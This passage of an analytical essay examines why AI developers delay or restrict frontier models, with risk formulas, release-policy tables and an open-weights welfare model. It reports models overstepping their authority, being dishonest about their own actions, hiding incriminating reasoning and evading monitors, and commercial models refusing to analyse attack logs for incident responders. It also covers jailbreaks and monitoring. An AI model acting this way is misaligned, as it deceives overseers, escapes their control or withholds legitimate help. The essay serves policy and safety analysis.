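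It is also unclear whether the bar was a fixed limit or a rule that each model must do no worse than the last. The difference matters if the last model scored 0%, because under the second rule a single violation would count as a regression. If the scope test had 100 cases, for example, a score of 0% would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 3%, so one or two violations by the next model could easily be chance.

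OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that week, and the same test results might not have blocked a launch at a quieter time. It had just paused training of its most capable models, and a Senate hearing on rogue agents was days away. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. These pressures don't make the reported faults less real, and OpenAI had little to gain from announcing a failed model the day before its annual developer conference.

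### Which part of the risk to reduce

A developer in this position has more choices than release or abandonment. The earlier formula for residual risk, h(1 − s), helps to sort them once it includes access. Let a be the share of the exposure under general release that remains when only approved users have the model. The model stays under the ceiling if

a × h × (1 − s) ≤ r

where h is the expected harm from general release without safeguards, s the share of harm that safeguards stop and r the risk ceiling. The developer can restrict access to lower a, improve the safeguards to raise s, or retrain the model to lower h.

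With h = 100 and r = 1, a general release (a = 1) needs safeguards that stop 99% of the harm. If the release is limited to approved users who account for only 2% of the exposure (a = 0.02), safeguards that stop 50% are enough. If retraining cuts h to 20, a general release needs safeguards that stop 95%.

| Model | Condition not met | What the developer changed | Did the model then meet the ceiling for general release? |
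|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Honesty about its own actions; staying within scope | Kept the base model for further training | No. OpenAI released a later model instead |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Acceptable risk from its hacking ability in public hands | Gave access only to chosen organisations | No. The access rules changed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards strong enough for its hacking ability | Strengthened safeguards and kept the strongest cyber functions for trusted testers | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement, for the limited version |
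| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Acceptable public risk from the version with fewer safeguards | Offered the public a more protected version | Fable did, in Anthropic's judgement. Mythos relies on access rules |
| Anthropic's models on hold in November 2026 | Misuse classifiers good enough for more capable models | Began improving the classifiers | Not by 30 November |

The right response depends on what makes the model unsafe. Vetting customers keeps a hacking tool away from criminals, but it would have helped much less with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could overstep while doing ordinary work for an honest customer. Limiting the release to fewer users would have reduced the number of such cases but not the risk in any one task.

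More monitoring might have stopped some of the unauthorised actions. But OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from adversarial tests like these, and that the model broke safety restrictions less often overall. Even so, the findings were a poor basis for releasing a more deceptive successor and relying on monitors to catch it.

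### Retraining GPT-6.1 Astra's base model

OpenAI said it would investigate what had caused the regression. It dropped the finished version of GPT-6.1 Astra but kept the base model, the underlying system before final training, and planned more reinforcement learning on it to produce later GPT-6 models. News outlets therefore disagreed over whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or postponed it, and both descriptions are defensible. Reuters described the release as scrapped, whereas Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, called it a delay.

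Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's figures, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that it reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and the High level for biology and chemistry. It was OpenAI's first public model with a High rating for self-improvement. OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

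Those changes don't address the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, because a stricter filter for dangerous requests doesn't make an agent more honest about its own work. The launch reports compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra on performance and price, but give no results for deception or scope. OpenAI presumably judged that the new model met the bar, since Jain had described that bar as a condition of release. It is unclear whether OpenAI removed both regressions or only reduced them, and whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from the base model that OpenAI had kept.

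Retraining is the only option that can remove the fault itself, and if it works, the developer doesn't have to restrict customers or functions. But it produces a new model, so the old capability and safety results no longer apply. For example, training an agent to ask permission more often could make it stop at every small obstacle, which would bring back the laziness and might push it below the capability floor. The developer needs to test the new model against both thresholds, on tasks not used in the retraining.

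Deception is particularly hard to correct this way because a developer can penalise only the false reports it detects, so the training may favour those the test misses. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on alignment tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI has not claimed that one change caused the other, but together they make a good score on a familiar honesty test less reassuring.

### Restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview

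In April 2026, Anthropic limited who could use Claude Mythos Preview but did not change the model itself. The model had found previously unknown flaws in major software, including bugs that had survived decades of review, and had exploited some of them. According to the advocacy group ARI, Anthropic had not trained it specifically to do this. Hacking was one of many areas in which it surpassed earlier models, so Anthropic could not have prevented the ability just by leaving out specialized hacking training.

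Instead of launching the model publicly, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, in which dozens of organisations used it to find and repair software flaws. They included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. These were sensible first users because their software is so widespread. When Microsoft repairs Windows, for example, people who use Windows are safer even if they have no access to Mythos. A restricted release can therefore deliver much of the public benefit of a defensive tool, which would not be true of a model used mainly for, say, tutoring children.

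The model never had to meet a ceiling for general release. In the formula, Anthropic lowered a and left h unchanged. The protection depends on keeping the approved group secure, because a criminal with a stolen account gets the same model as Cisco. Anthropic also has to choose who benefits. A regional hospital with old software may need help more than Apple does, but it's less likely to be approved.

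Restriction also gives defenders only limited time. ARI expected other developers to match the model's abilities within weeks or months, and open-weight models to follow. Defenders benefit from the delay if they find flaws, write patches and get users to install them before other models catch up. Customers who postpone updates don't benefit, and may be worse off, because attackers can use a published patch to find the flaw.

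ARI praised Anthropic's restraint but pointed out that it was voluntary. As a contrast, ARI cited critics' allegation that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, without some safeguards that the rating required. The allegation doesn't prove a breach, but ARI's point about voluntary restraint stands whether or not there was one.

### Withholding functions of GPT-6 Astra

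GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability met the Critical threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on the model until that work met stricter security controls, Infosecurity Magazine reported. OpenAI also slowed the release to add safety tests. It then released the model widely but limited the strongest cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

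OpenAI also staged the launch, giving the model first to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers due to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this to the Mythos restriction, because the early users were businesses that could look for vulnerabilities in their systems. The resemblance is limited because Mythos Preview had no date for general release, while the Daybreak organisations had a head start of only a few days, which is barely enough time to find a serious flaw, let alone repair it.

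OpenAI had to have adequate protection against a Critical ability. It trained GPT-6 Astra to resist jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sessions. It also reran attacks that had worked in earlier tests to check that they now failed. The model can refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses when they come from users flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI also monitors every outside session in which the model uses tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself.

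These measures may not have made the model much less useful. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. If so, its safety score s rose without lowering its capability score.

The public version probably still has the "withheld" functions behind safeguards, since OpenAI describes safeguards on one model, not a separate model without the dangerous knowledge. A user who defeats those safeguards might recover some of the functions, whereas someone without an approved account can't even try this with Mythos Preview. With general access, a is 1 and nearly all the protection has to come from s. In its overview, OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, but this compares it with its predecessor, so we can't tell from it how often a skilled attacker succeeds.

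GPT-6 Astra is therefore a mixed case. OpenAI improved its safeguards and then judged that the limited version met the ceiling, but it changed the access rules for the full cybersecurity functions.

### One model as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic turned a similar division into two products. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), a Chinese news report on GPT-6 Astra, mentions that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 together at the start of September. The earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. If the new pair follows that design, the general public uses Fable 5.1 and a smaller approved group uses Mythos 5.1, which refuses fewer requests.

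The developer then has to apply the gate to each version separately. In the numerical example above, Fable would need safeguards that stop 99% of the harm and Mythos only 50%, although h is the same for both. The capability floors can differ too. A version for security specialists is of little use if it refuses to analyse malware, but most of Fable's customers would never notice that refusal.

A single set of safeguards would either obstruct the specialists or leave the public exposed. Releasing one model in two versions with different safeguards avoids this without the expense of training a second model. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's tiers for GPT-6 Astra, and the two companies' approaches differ partly in packaging. Separate names do make it easier for a customer or an auditor to tell which safeguards are supposed to apply.

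Only the safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so a jailbreak that works on Fable gives an attacker some of what Anthropic meant to reserve for approved users. The Amazon jailbreak of Fable 5 in June did this on a small scale. The government's response also covered Mythos 5, so approved users lost access because of a fault in the public version. Anthropic addressed the jailbreak with a new classifier and left the model unchanged.

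### Waiting for better classifiers

Amodei's essay of 30 November described three delays at Anthropic. The company had postponed early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January. It had limited staff use of a frontier model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" it thought more capable models required. Johnson, who quotes the passage, applies the six weeks to the release pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* apply them only to training. The release pause has a condition for ending but no announced end date.

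As the formula predicts, a classifier that was adequate for Anthropic's existing models may not be for a more capable one. Waiting suits this fault better than retraining, because the classifiers are separate programs that Anthropic can improve without changing what the model can do. Anthropic had a defense against the Amazon jailbreak within three weeks, but blocking a technique that researchers have already demonstrated is much easier than meeting a general standard for resisting attacks nobody has tried yet.

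Business Today reports that Anthropic moved dozens of people from training and running models to security, alignment and monitoring, and was shifting well over 100 in that direction. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing environments to make its most sensitive weights harder to steal. These steps mostly protect against theft or misbehaviour inside the company. They don't show how close the misuse classifiers are to the required standard, for which Anthropic has not published a number.

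The hold covers general release, not all releases, so it appears to leave restricted release open. Scripps News notes that Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Fable and Mythos. The models concerned had not met the ceiling when Amodei published his essay, and no new access rule has replaced that condition.

### Use inside the company

A developer can still use a model internally after it fails the release gate. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company too, "but when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". The "but" implies a lower bar for staff use. Jain did not say whether employees would keep using GPT-6.1 Astra.

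The Preparedness Framework makes a similar distinction. OpenAI mostly applies the High threshold to release, and only the Critical threshold applies "irrespective of deployment plans". The company's newer rules have added more checks on internal use.

| | Internal use at OpenAI | Public release at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main safeguard trigger in the framework | Critical, with an earlier trigger for large-scale use of a model rated High for cybersecurity | High |
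| Alignment tests | For GPT-6 Astra, an evaluation that could block staff use | The "extremely high bar" that GPT-6.1 Astra missed |
| Monitoring | All internal deployments that use tools | For GPT-6 Astra, all outside use of tools |
| Who might misuse the model | Employees and anyone who steals their access | Any customer, including criminals |
| What the model may reach | Company code, staff messages and internal systems | Whatever the customer connects to it |

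OpenAI's handling of the long-running internal model it paused in July 2026 shows how the lower bar can work. Before resuming limited use, the company built a monitor that could pause a session and alert the employee, who could continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every one they missed to be low-severity.

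This tested the safeguards and didn't require the model to have lost its tendency to misbehave. That can be reasonable when a trained employee is watching, knows the model's faults and can report a new one to the people who built it. A member of the public who has asked an agent to book a holiday has none of these advantages. Because the replay used familiar incidents, it was also better evidence that the monitor would catch the same behaviour again than that it would catch something new.

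Anthropic's experimental two-week wait applies to using a new model to develop future ones, but security and alignment work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. This order makes sense because safety researchers need to study a model early, and a flaw in the model could carry over into its successors. However, two weeks is a short time to find a fault that appears only during long tasks.

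The case for a lower safety bar for internal use is strongest when the risk is misuse. A company knows who its employees are, and few of them want help with a biological weapon, so a model may need much better classifiers for the public than for staff. This argument doesn't apply to a model that misbehaves on its own. An agent can exceed its authority even when its user has good intentions, and an agent inside an AI company may be able to reach the code, monitors and experiments its developer relies on.

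The number of users matters less here than it seems to. OpenAI's simulation used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If an agent seriously overstepped in one task out of 1,000, there would be about 54 cases, any of which could affect systems that ordinary customers never touch. Public use would produce many more cases, but most would involve a single customer's files.

A more consistent policy would set separate bars for the two dangers. Staff could use a model with weaker misuse filters than the public gets, but wherever the model has more access inside the company than outside, its tests for honesty and staying within scope would be at least as strict. Under this policy, the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers would also have kept it away from OpenAI's own code, except in a sealed environment where researchers could study them. Amodei's November essay goes partway by calling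 for risk assessment rules that cover models used internally. Without such rules, a company can announce that it has held back a model and still use it to build the next one.

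## What blocking a capable model costs and gains

Holding back a model benefits society if the harm that the delay prevents exceeds the benefits people forgo plus any harm from rivals that fill the gap. In symbols, a delay pays if

P > B + F

where P is the harm prevented, B the benefits forgone and F the harm that rivals add. A developer with a fixed ceiling doesn't make this comparison before each launch, but the comparison can show whether the ceiling is in roughly the right place.

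| Term | What it covers | Can anyone estimate it? |
|---|---|---|
| P | Harm the model would have done during the delay, minus what attackers would have done with other tools | Roughly for cyberattacks, hardly at all for biological weapons |
| B | What users would have gained over the best model they already had | Partly, from prices and usage |
| F | Harm from customers moving to a less careful developer, or from that developer gaining influence | Barely, since it depends on who switches and how good the rival's safeguards are |

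The developer's lost revenue may be its largest loss, but it is not a separate term in the loss to society. If a customer pays OpenAI instead of Anthropic for four months, most of the revenue moves from one company to the other, and society loses the difference in quality between the two services.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in cybercrime. Four months without public access would therefore prevent up to $23 billion of harm, or half that if criminals could get an equally good model elsewhere after two months. By comparison, Anthropic's whole revenue in the first half of 2026 was roughly $16 billion, based on figures in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. So the delay looks worthwhile, but only provisionally, because the $68 billion estimate is very uncertain, users often gain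 more from a product than they pay for it, and comparable estimates of B and F appear to be lacking.

### A model of withholding open weights

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works through the comparison for a developer that could publish a model's weights. The developer has four options:

- keep the model under controlled access, on its own servers or for approved users
- give selected defenders an early copy, then publish the weights after a window of length τ
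- publish the weights at once with default safeguards
- publish them at once with minimal restrictions

If a developer withholds a capable model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute. They might steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers or wait for a rival's release. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations and may also find substitutes, but often more slowly.

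Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ_S per year, so their average wait is 1/λ_S years. Defenders do so at a rate λ_D. The baseline values are 0.95 and 0.70, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. The model also discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year. If the developer never publishes the weights, each group's discounted time with the capability is

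A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

If the developer withholds the model permanently, attackers have access for 2.09 years and defenders for 1.90, compared with 2.86 for both if the developer publishes immediately. Permanent withholding therefore reduces the attackers' access time by 27% and the defenders' by 33%. Whenever λ_S is higher than λ_D, withholding takes more access from defenders than from the attackers it targets.

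Those percentages depend heavily on the discount rate. At 5% a year, withholding would take away only 5% of the attackers' time, because a delay of about a year is short compared with decades of later use. A high rate may suit models that soon go out of date, but Commey doesn't vary the rate in any of the sensitivity tests.

If the model's full usefulness to a group is q, and the group finds substitutes at rate λ, release adds q × e^(−λt) after t years, since the group might have found a substitute by then anyway. If the model is equally useful to sophisticated attackers and defenders, release at the baseline rates adds 39% of q for the attackers after one year and 50% for the defenders. Defenders gain less than these attackers if they find substitutes faster. For example, with λ_S at 0.2 and λ_D at 1.5, the attackers gain 82% of q and the defenders 22%. Opportunistic attackers have almost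 no other way to get the capability, so they gain nearly all of q and are often the best reason to withhold the model.

In a simplified version of the model, release becomes better than permanent control once λ_S passes a threshold:

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the net loss from release if attackers could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do with permanent access. If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35, so release is better when attackers would wait less than 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.8, release is better only when the average wait would be less than about nine months. There is no threshold when opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are so large that control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers would find a substitute, or when the benefits are so large that release is better however long they would take.

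An early copy for defenders helps only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate μ, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With the baseline μ of 2.5, defenders take about five months on average to deploy patches. A two-month window then succeeds 32% of the time, a four-month window about half the time, a one-year window 70% of the time and an unlimited window at most 72% of the time. If defenders took two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year window would succeed only 11% of the time. A developer that announces a head start therefore needs to know how quickly its partners install patches.

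Commey combines these effects with benefits and misuse in a fuller model that calculates welfare in arbitrary units, where higher is better, and then runs the model with 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
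| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Some form of withholding is best in about half of the combinations. Commey chose the ranges for illustration, so this isn't the probability that withholding is right. Widening the ranges raises the share of combinations in which controlled access is best to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowers it to 7.7%. The direction of the effects is more informative. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. It does worse as sophisticated attackers get faster, or as wider access brings larger benefits.

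### From open weights to hosted models

Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra were candidates for sale through their developers' own services. Commey counts such services as controlled access, whether they are open to everyone or only to a few approved firms. Commey's model therefore doesn't compare general with restricted release of a hosted model, and its welfare figures don't apply to the release decisions for those two systems.

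The reasoning about substitutes does carry over. In tests cited by Commey, the UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to eido-askayo's *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). Delaying a release to keep such skills from capable attackers thus seems to hold them back by months. This estimate is rough, because an attacker needs time to put a new model to use and may have stolen access earlier.

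Irreversibility applies much less to hosted models. A developer can switch off a hosted model or add a classifier, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and attackers have to get around the safeguards because they can't delete them. Both facts weaken the case for a long delay.

The model also doesn't cover a fault like that of GPT-6.1 Astra, which could overstep its authority while working for an honest customer. If the customer keeps using GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, the delay prevents whatever extra damage the newer version would have done, even if hackers have a substitute for it.

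### What developers say they lost

The best-known statement of loss is a post on X by Dario Amodei on 21 October 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once stronger cyber safeguards were ready. He added, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Constantin explains that Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, after a backlash over a leaked Anthropic draft of an AI bill. The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei said had cost the company commercially. He linked to the post in his November essay and repeated the general claim, again without a figure.

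This claim is self-reported and was made in self-defence, and the size of the lead is uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April. Its results on the simulated network attack described earlier were too close to Mythos's to separate, which suggests that Mythos led by about two months in that skill. Mythos may have been further ahead in others.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the share prospectus filed on 26 October, warns investors that the company's safety measures may make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Şafak. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), drawing on Reuters, adds that the company had delayed early training of a new model for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic told investors that such pauses could postpone revenue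 and leave it behind competitors.

These warnings deserve more trust than a post on X because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a risk factor describes what could happen, and companies have reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. The filing might also understate the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi thinks the company played this down because it wanted to look like a normal business.

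Anthropic's revenue figures don't show whether delaying Mythos hurt sales. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so four months without a flagship could be expensive. Yet revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter, for most of which the general public had no access to Mythos, and by only 45% in the third, after the launch. thezvi blames the slowdown largely on how Anthropic's models compared with OpenAI's. Revenue might still have grown faster without the delay.

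OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's six-week postponement falls within that range, and Amodei wrote, in a passage that Lotz quotes, that it is "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI also reportedly referred to a "real competitive cost", but that report has no confirmed first-hand source, so it adds no evidence.

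### Checking that a delay happened

Outsiders can verify a delay only if they know when the model would otherwise have appeared, and usually only the developer knows that. Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog, makes this complaint about the postponement Anthropic announced on 30 November. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date for training or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are ready. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argued more broadly that even where companies had safety frameworks, outsiders couldn't verify that the companies were following them or that the frameworks worked.

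Some delays leave public evidence. The prospectus disclosed Anthropic's training delay a month before Amodei's essay, and because lying in a prospectus carries legal risk, even the blog's author was persuaded that something had changed. Drafts about Mythos leaked in March, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to 150 orgs ahead of IPO filing*, so outsiders can confirm that the project existed at least two months before general release, but not that the model was ready to sell.

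Embedded evaluators could do better, since they can see internal schedules. A developer could give them a dated launch plan before it knows the safety results, which would make it hard to invent a delay afterwards. But the evaluators would also have to be free to publish their findings. On 5 November, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, and Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

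### Rivals that don't wait

Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that when one company considers a model too dangerous to release, another can release a similar one with little testing. On this view, one company's restraint mainly moves customers, money and influence to less careful companies.

How serious this is depends on the developer's lead. While nobody else has a comparable model, customers can't get the same capability elsewhere, so F is small and P is large. As rivals catch up, F rises and P falls. A leading company therefore loses least by waiting, but each month of waiting reduces the lead that limits its losses. The clauses that let companies loosen their ceilings when rivals match them follow the same logic.

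Amodei replies that restraint can spread, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic's example is influential because the company is ahead, but he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

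The evidence is mostly his own recollection. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, OpenAI did limit GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions to trusted testers, but its framework already required strong safeguards for such a model, so it might have done this anyway. GLM-5.3 came out with open weights, so its users can remove any safeguards. Setting an example seems at best to influence companies that already care about their reputation for safety.

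Anthropic doubts how far one company can slow down alone. thezvi reads its prospectus as saying that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A month later Amodei announced a six-week delay that bound only Anthropic, so the company was evidently willing to go first for that long.

### Chosen partners and excluded defenders

Restricting a model gives its developer the power to decide who gets it. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi points out that Anthropic could have exploited the flaws Mythos found in every major operating system and browser but chose to have them repaired, and asks who should decide on wider access. Under the prospectus, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, although an independent trust can elect most of the directors. Google and Amazon, two of the first partners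 to get Mythos, are also Anthropic's shareholders, suppliers and resellers. An outsider can't easily tell whether they were chosen more for the reach of their software or for these commercial ties, though the ties don't make them bad choices.

Commey adds that a developer can profit from restricting access even when doing so doesn't improve security. Controlled access protects subscription revenue, keeps customers dependent and yields data about how they use the model. A company that gets these benefits, and doesn't bear the losses of defenders left without access, may restrict too much. It may also restrict too little, because publishing weights can undercut a competitor's product while the harm from misuse falls on other people.

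LeoDex reports that the early partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws the model had identified in its Firefox browser. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. This is good evidence that a restricted release can help defenders, but it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners repaired, how many attacks that prevented, or what an excluded hospital would have found in its own systems.

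Restricting a model can deprive defenders of help. When Hugging Face responded to the July attack, its team wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. According to Commey, commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The refusals came from safeguards on models already for sale, so the case is as relevant to how developers design a release as to whether they delay it. One incident can't show how often this happens. A developer could reduce the problem by vetting emergency responders in advance and giving them a version that refuses less.

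Giving chosen partners access also creates a risk of leaks. Tech Trenches says an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Commey's formula for a defenders' window doesn't account for leaks from these partners, so a real window would succeed less often than the percentages above suggest.

### Warnings as marketing

Calling a model too dangerous to sell also implies that it is powerful. Days after Anthropic announced Mythos, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding the model "could pay off in the long run" for the company, which was valued at about $380 billion and reportedly preparing to list its shares. Tech Trenches lists several warnings that Anthropic issued close to a launch or fundraising event, but acknowledges that this doesn't prove the timing was deliberate.

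The coincidences are weak evidence. Anthropic had at least four launches or steps towards its listing in the 80 days from 1 September to 19 November, or about one every 20 days. An essay published on a random date in that period would usually have fallen within ten days of one of them.

The claim about Mythos was also unusually easy to check. thezvi argues that Anthropic had shown numerous real bugs and enlisted the world's largest technology and security firms, so a false claim would have been exposed quickly. The AI Security Institute's tests later supported the claim. Outsiders can't check claims in these ways when a model stays inside the company.

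Anthropic also has a financial interest in caution that doesn't depend on publicity. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in the prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A warning that helps prevent such an incident can therefore be both sincere and profitable. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the November essay, but the stock was joining major indexes that day, so the rise doesn't measure investors' view of the delay.

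The evidence behind the warning matters more than the developer's motive for giving it. If the developer publishes its test results, or lets an outside body confirm them, the public can judge the evidence as well as the developer's sincerity.

### How a company could game the gate

Commey defines a developer's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm it bears. If a release would earn $3 billion and do $10 billion of harm, and the developer would bear a tenth of that harm, it would gain $2 billion by releasing. A gate that blocks the release therefore gives the developer a $2 billion incentive to get around it.

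The easiest way for a company to avoid blocking a model is to redefine the ceiling. Anthropic and Meta both rewrote their policies in 2026, and parts of each became more permissive. This doesn't prove gaming, because early thresholds were often vague and some needed correction. The case for gaming would be stronger if changes tended to come just as a model was about to fail, but testing for that requires dated internal results, which companies don't normally publish.

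Companies can also try to shape a ceiling set by law. Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Tech Trenches contrasts this with the broader power to block models that Amodei proposed six weeks later. Amodei may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may have asked Congress for less than it asks for in public.

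A developer can avoid review by splitting a release into small steps if the rule compares each model only with the last one. Suppose a full safety review is required only when a model scores at least 10% higher than its predecessor on a test of dangerous skills. Five releases that each gain 9% would raise the score by 54% without a review. Comparing each model with the last one that had a full review would close this gap, because the second release would trigger a review. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a similar gap, since it applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do. Frequent small releases also have ordinary commercial explanations, so their number alone isn't evidence of evasion.

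A company can also train a model to do well on a familiar safety test without making it safer, even if nobody intends to cheat. This could explain why GPT-6 Astra has better alignment results but is harder to monitor, though ordinary progress could also explain it. An outside group with private tests could help determine which explanation is right, provided the developer never trained on those tests and didn't learn much from repeated attempts.

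A gate that covers only release still lets a company use the model internally. By thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A company that needs its best model mainly for research may not mind much if the gate delays release for a while.
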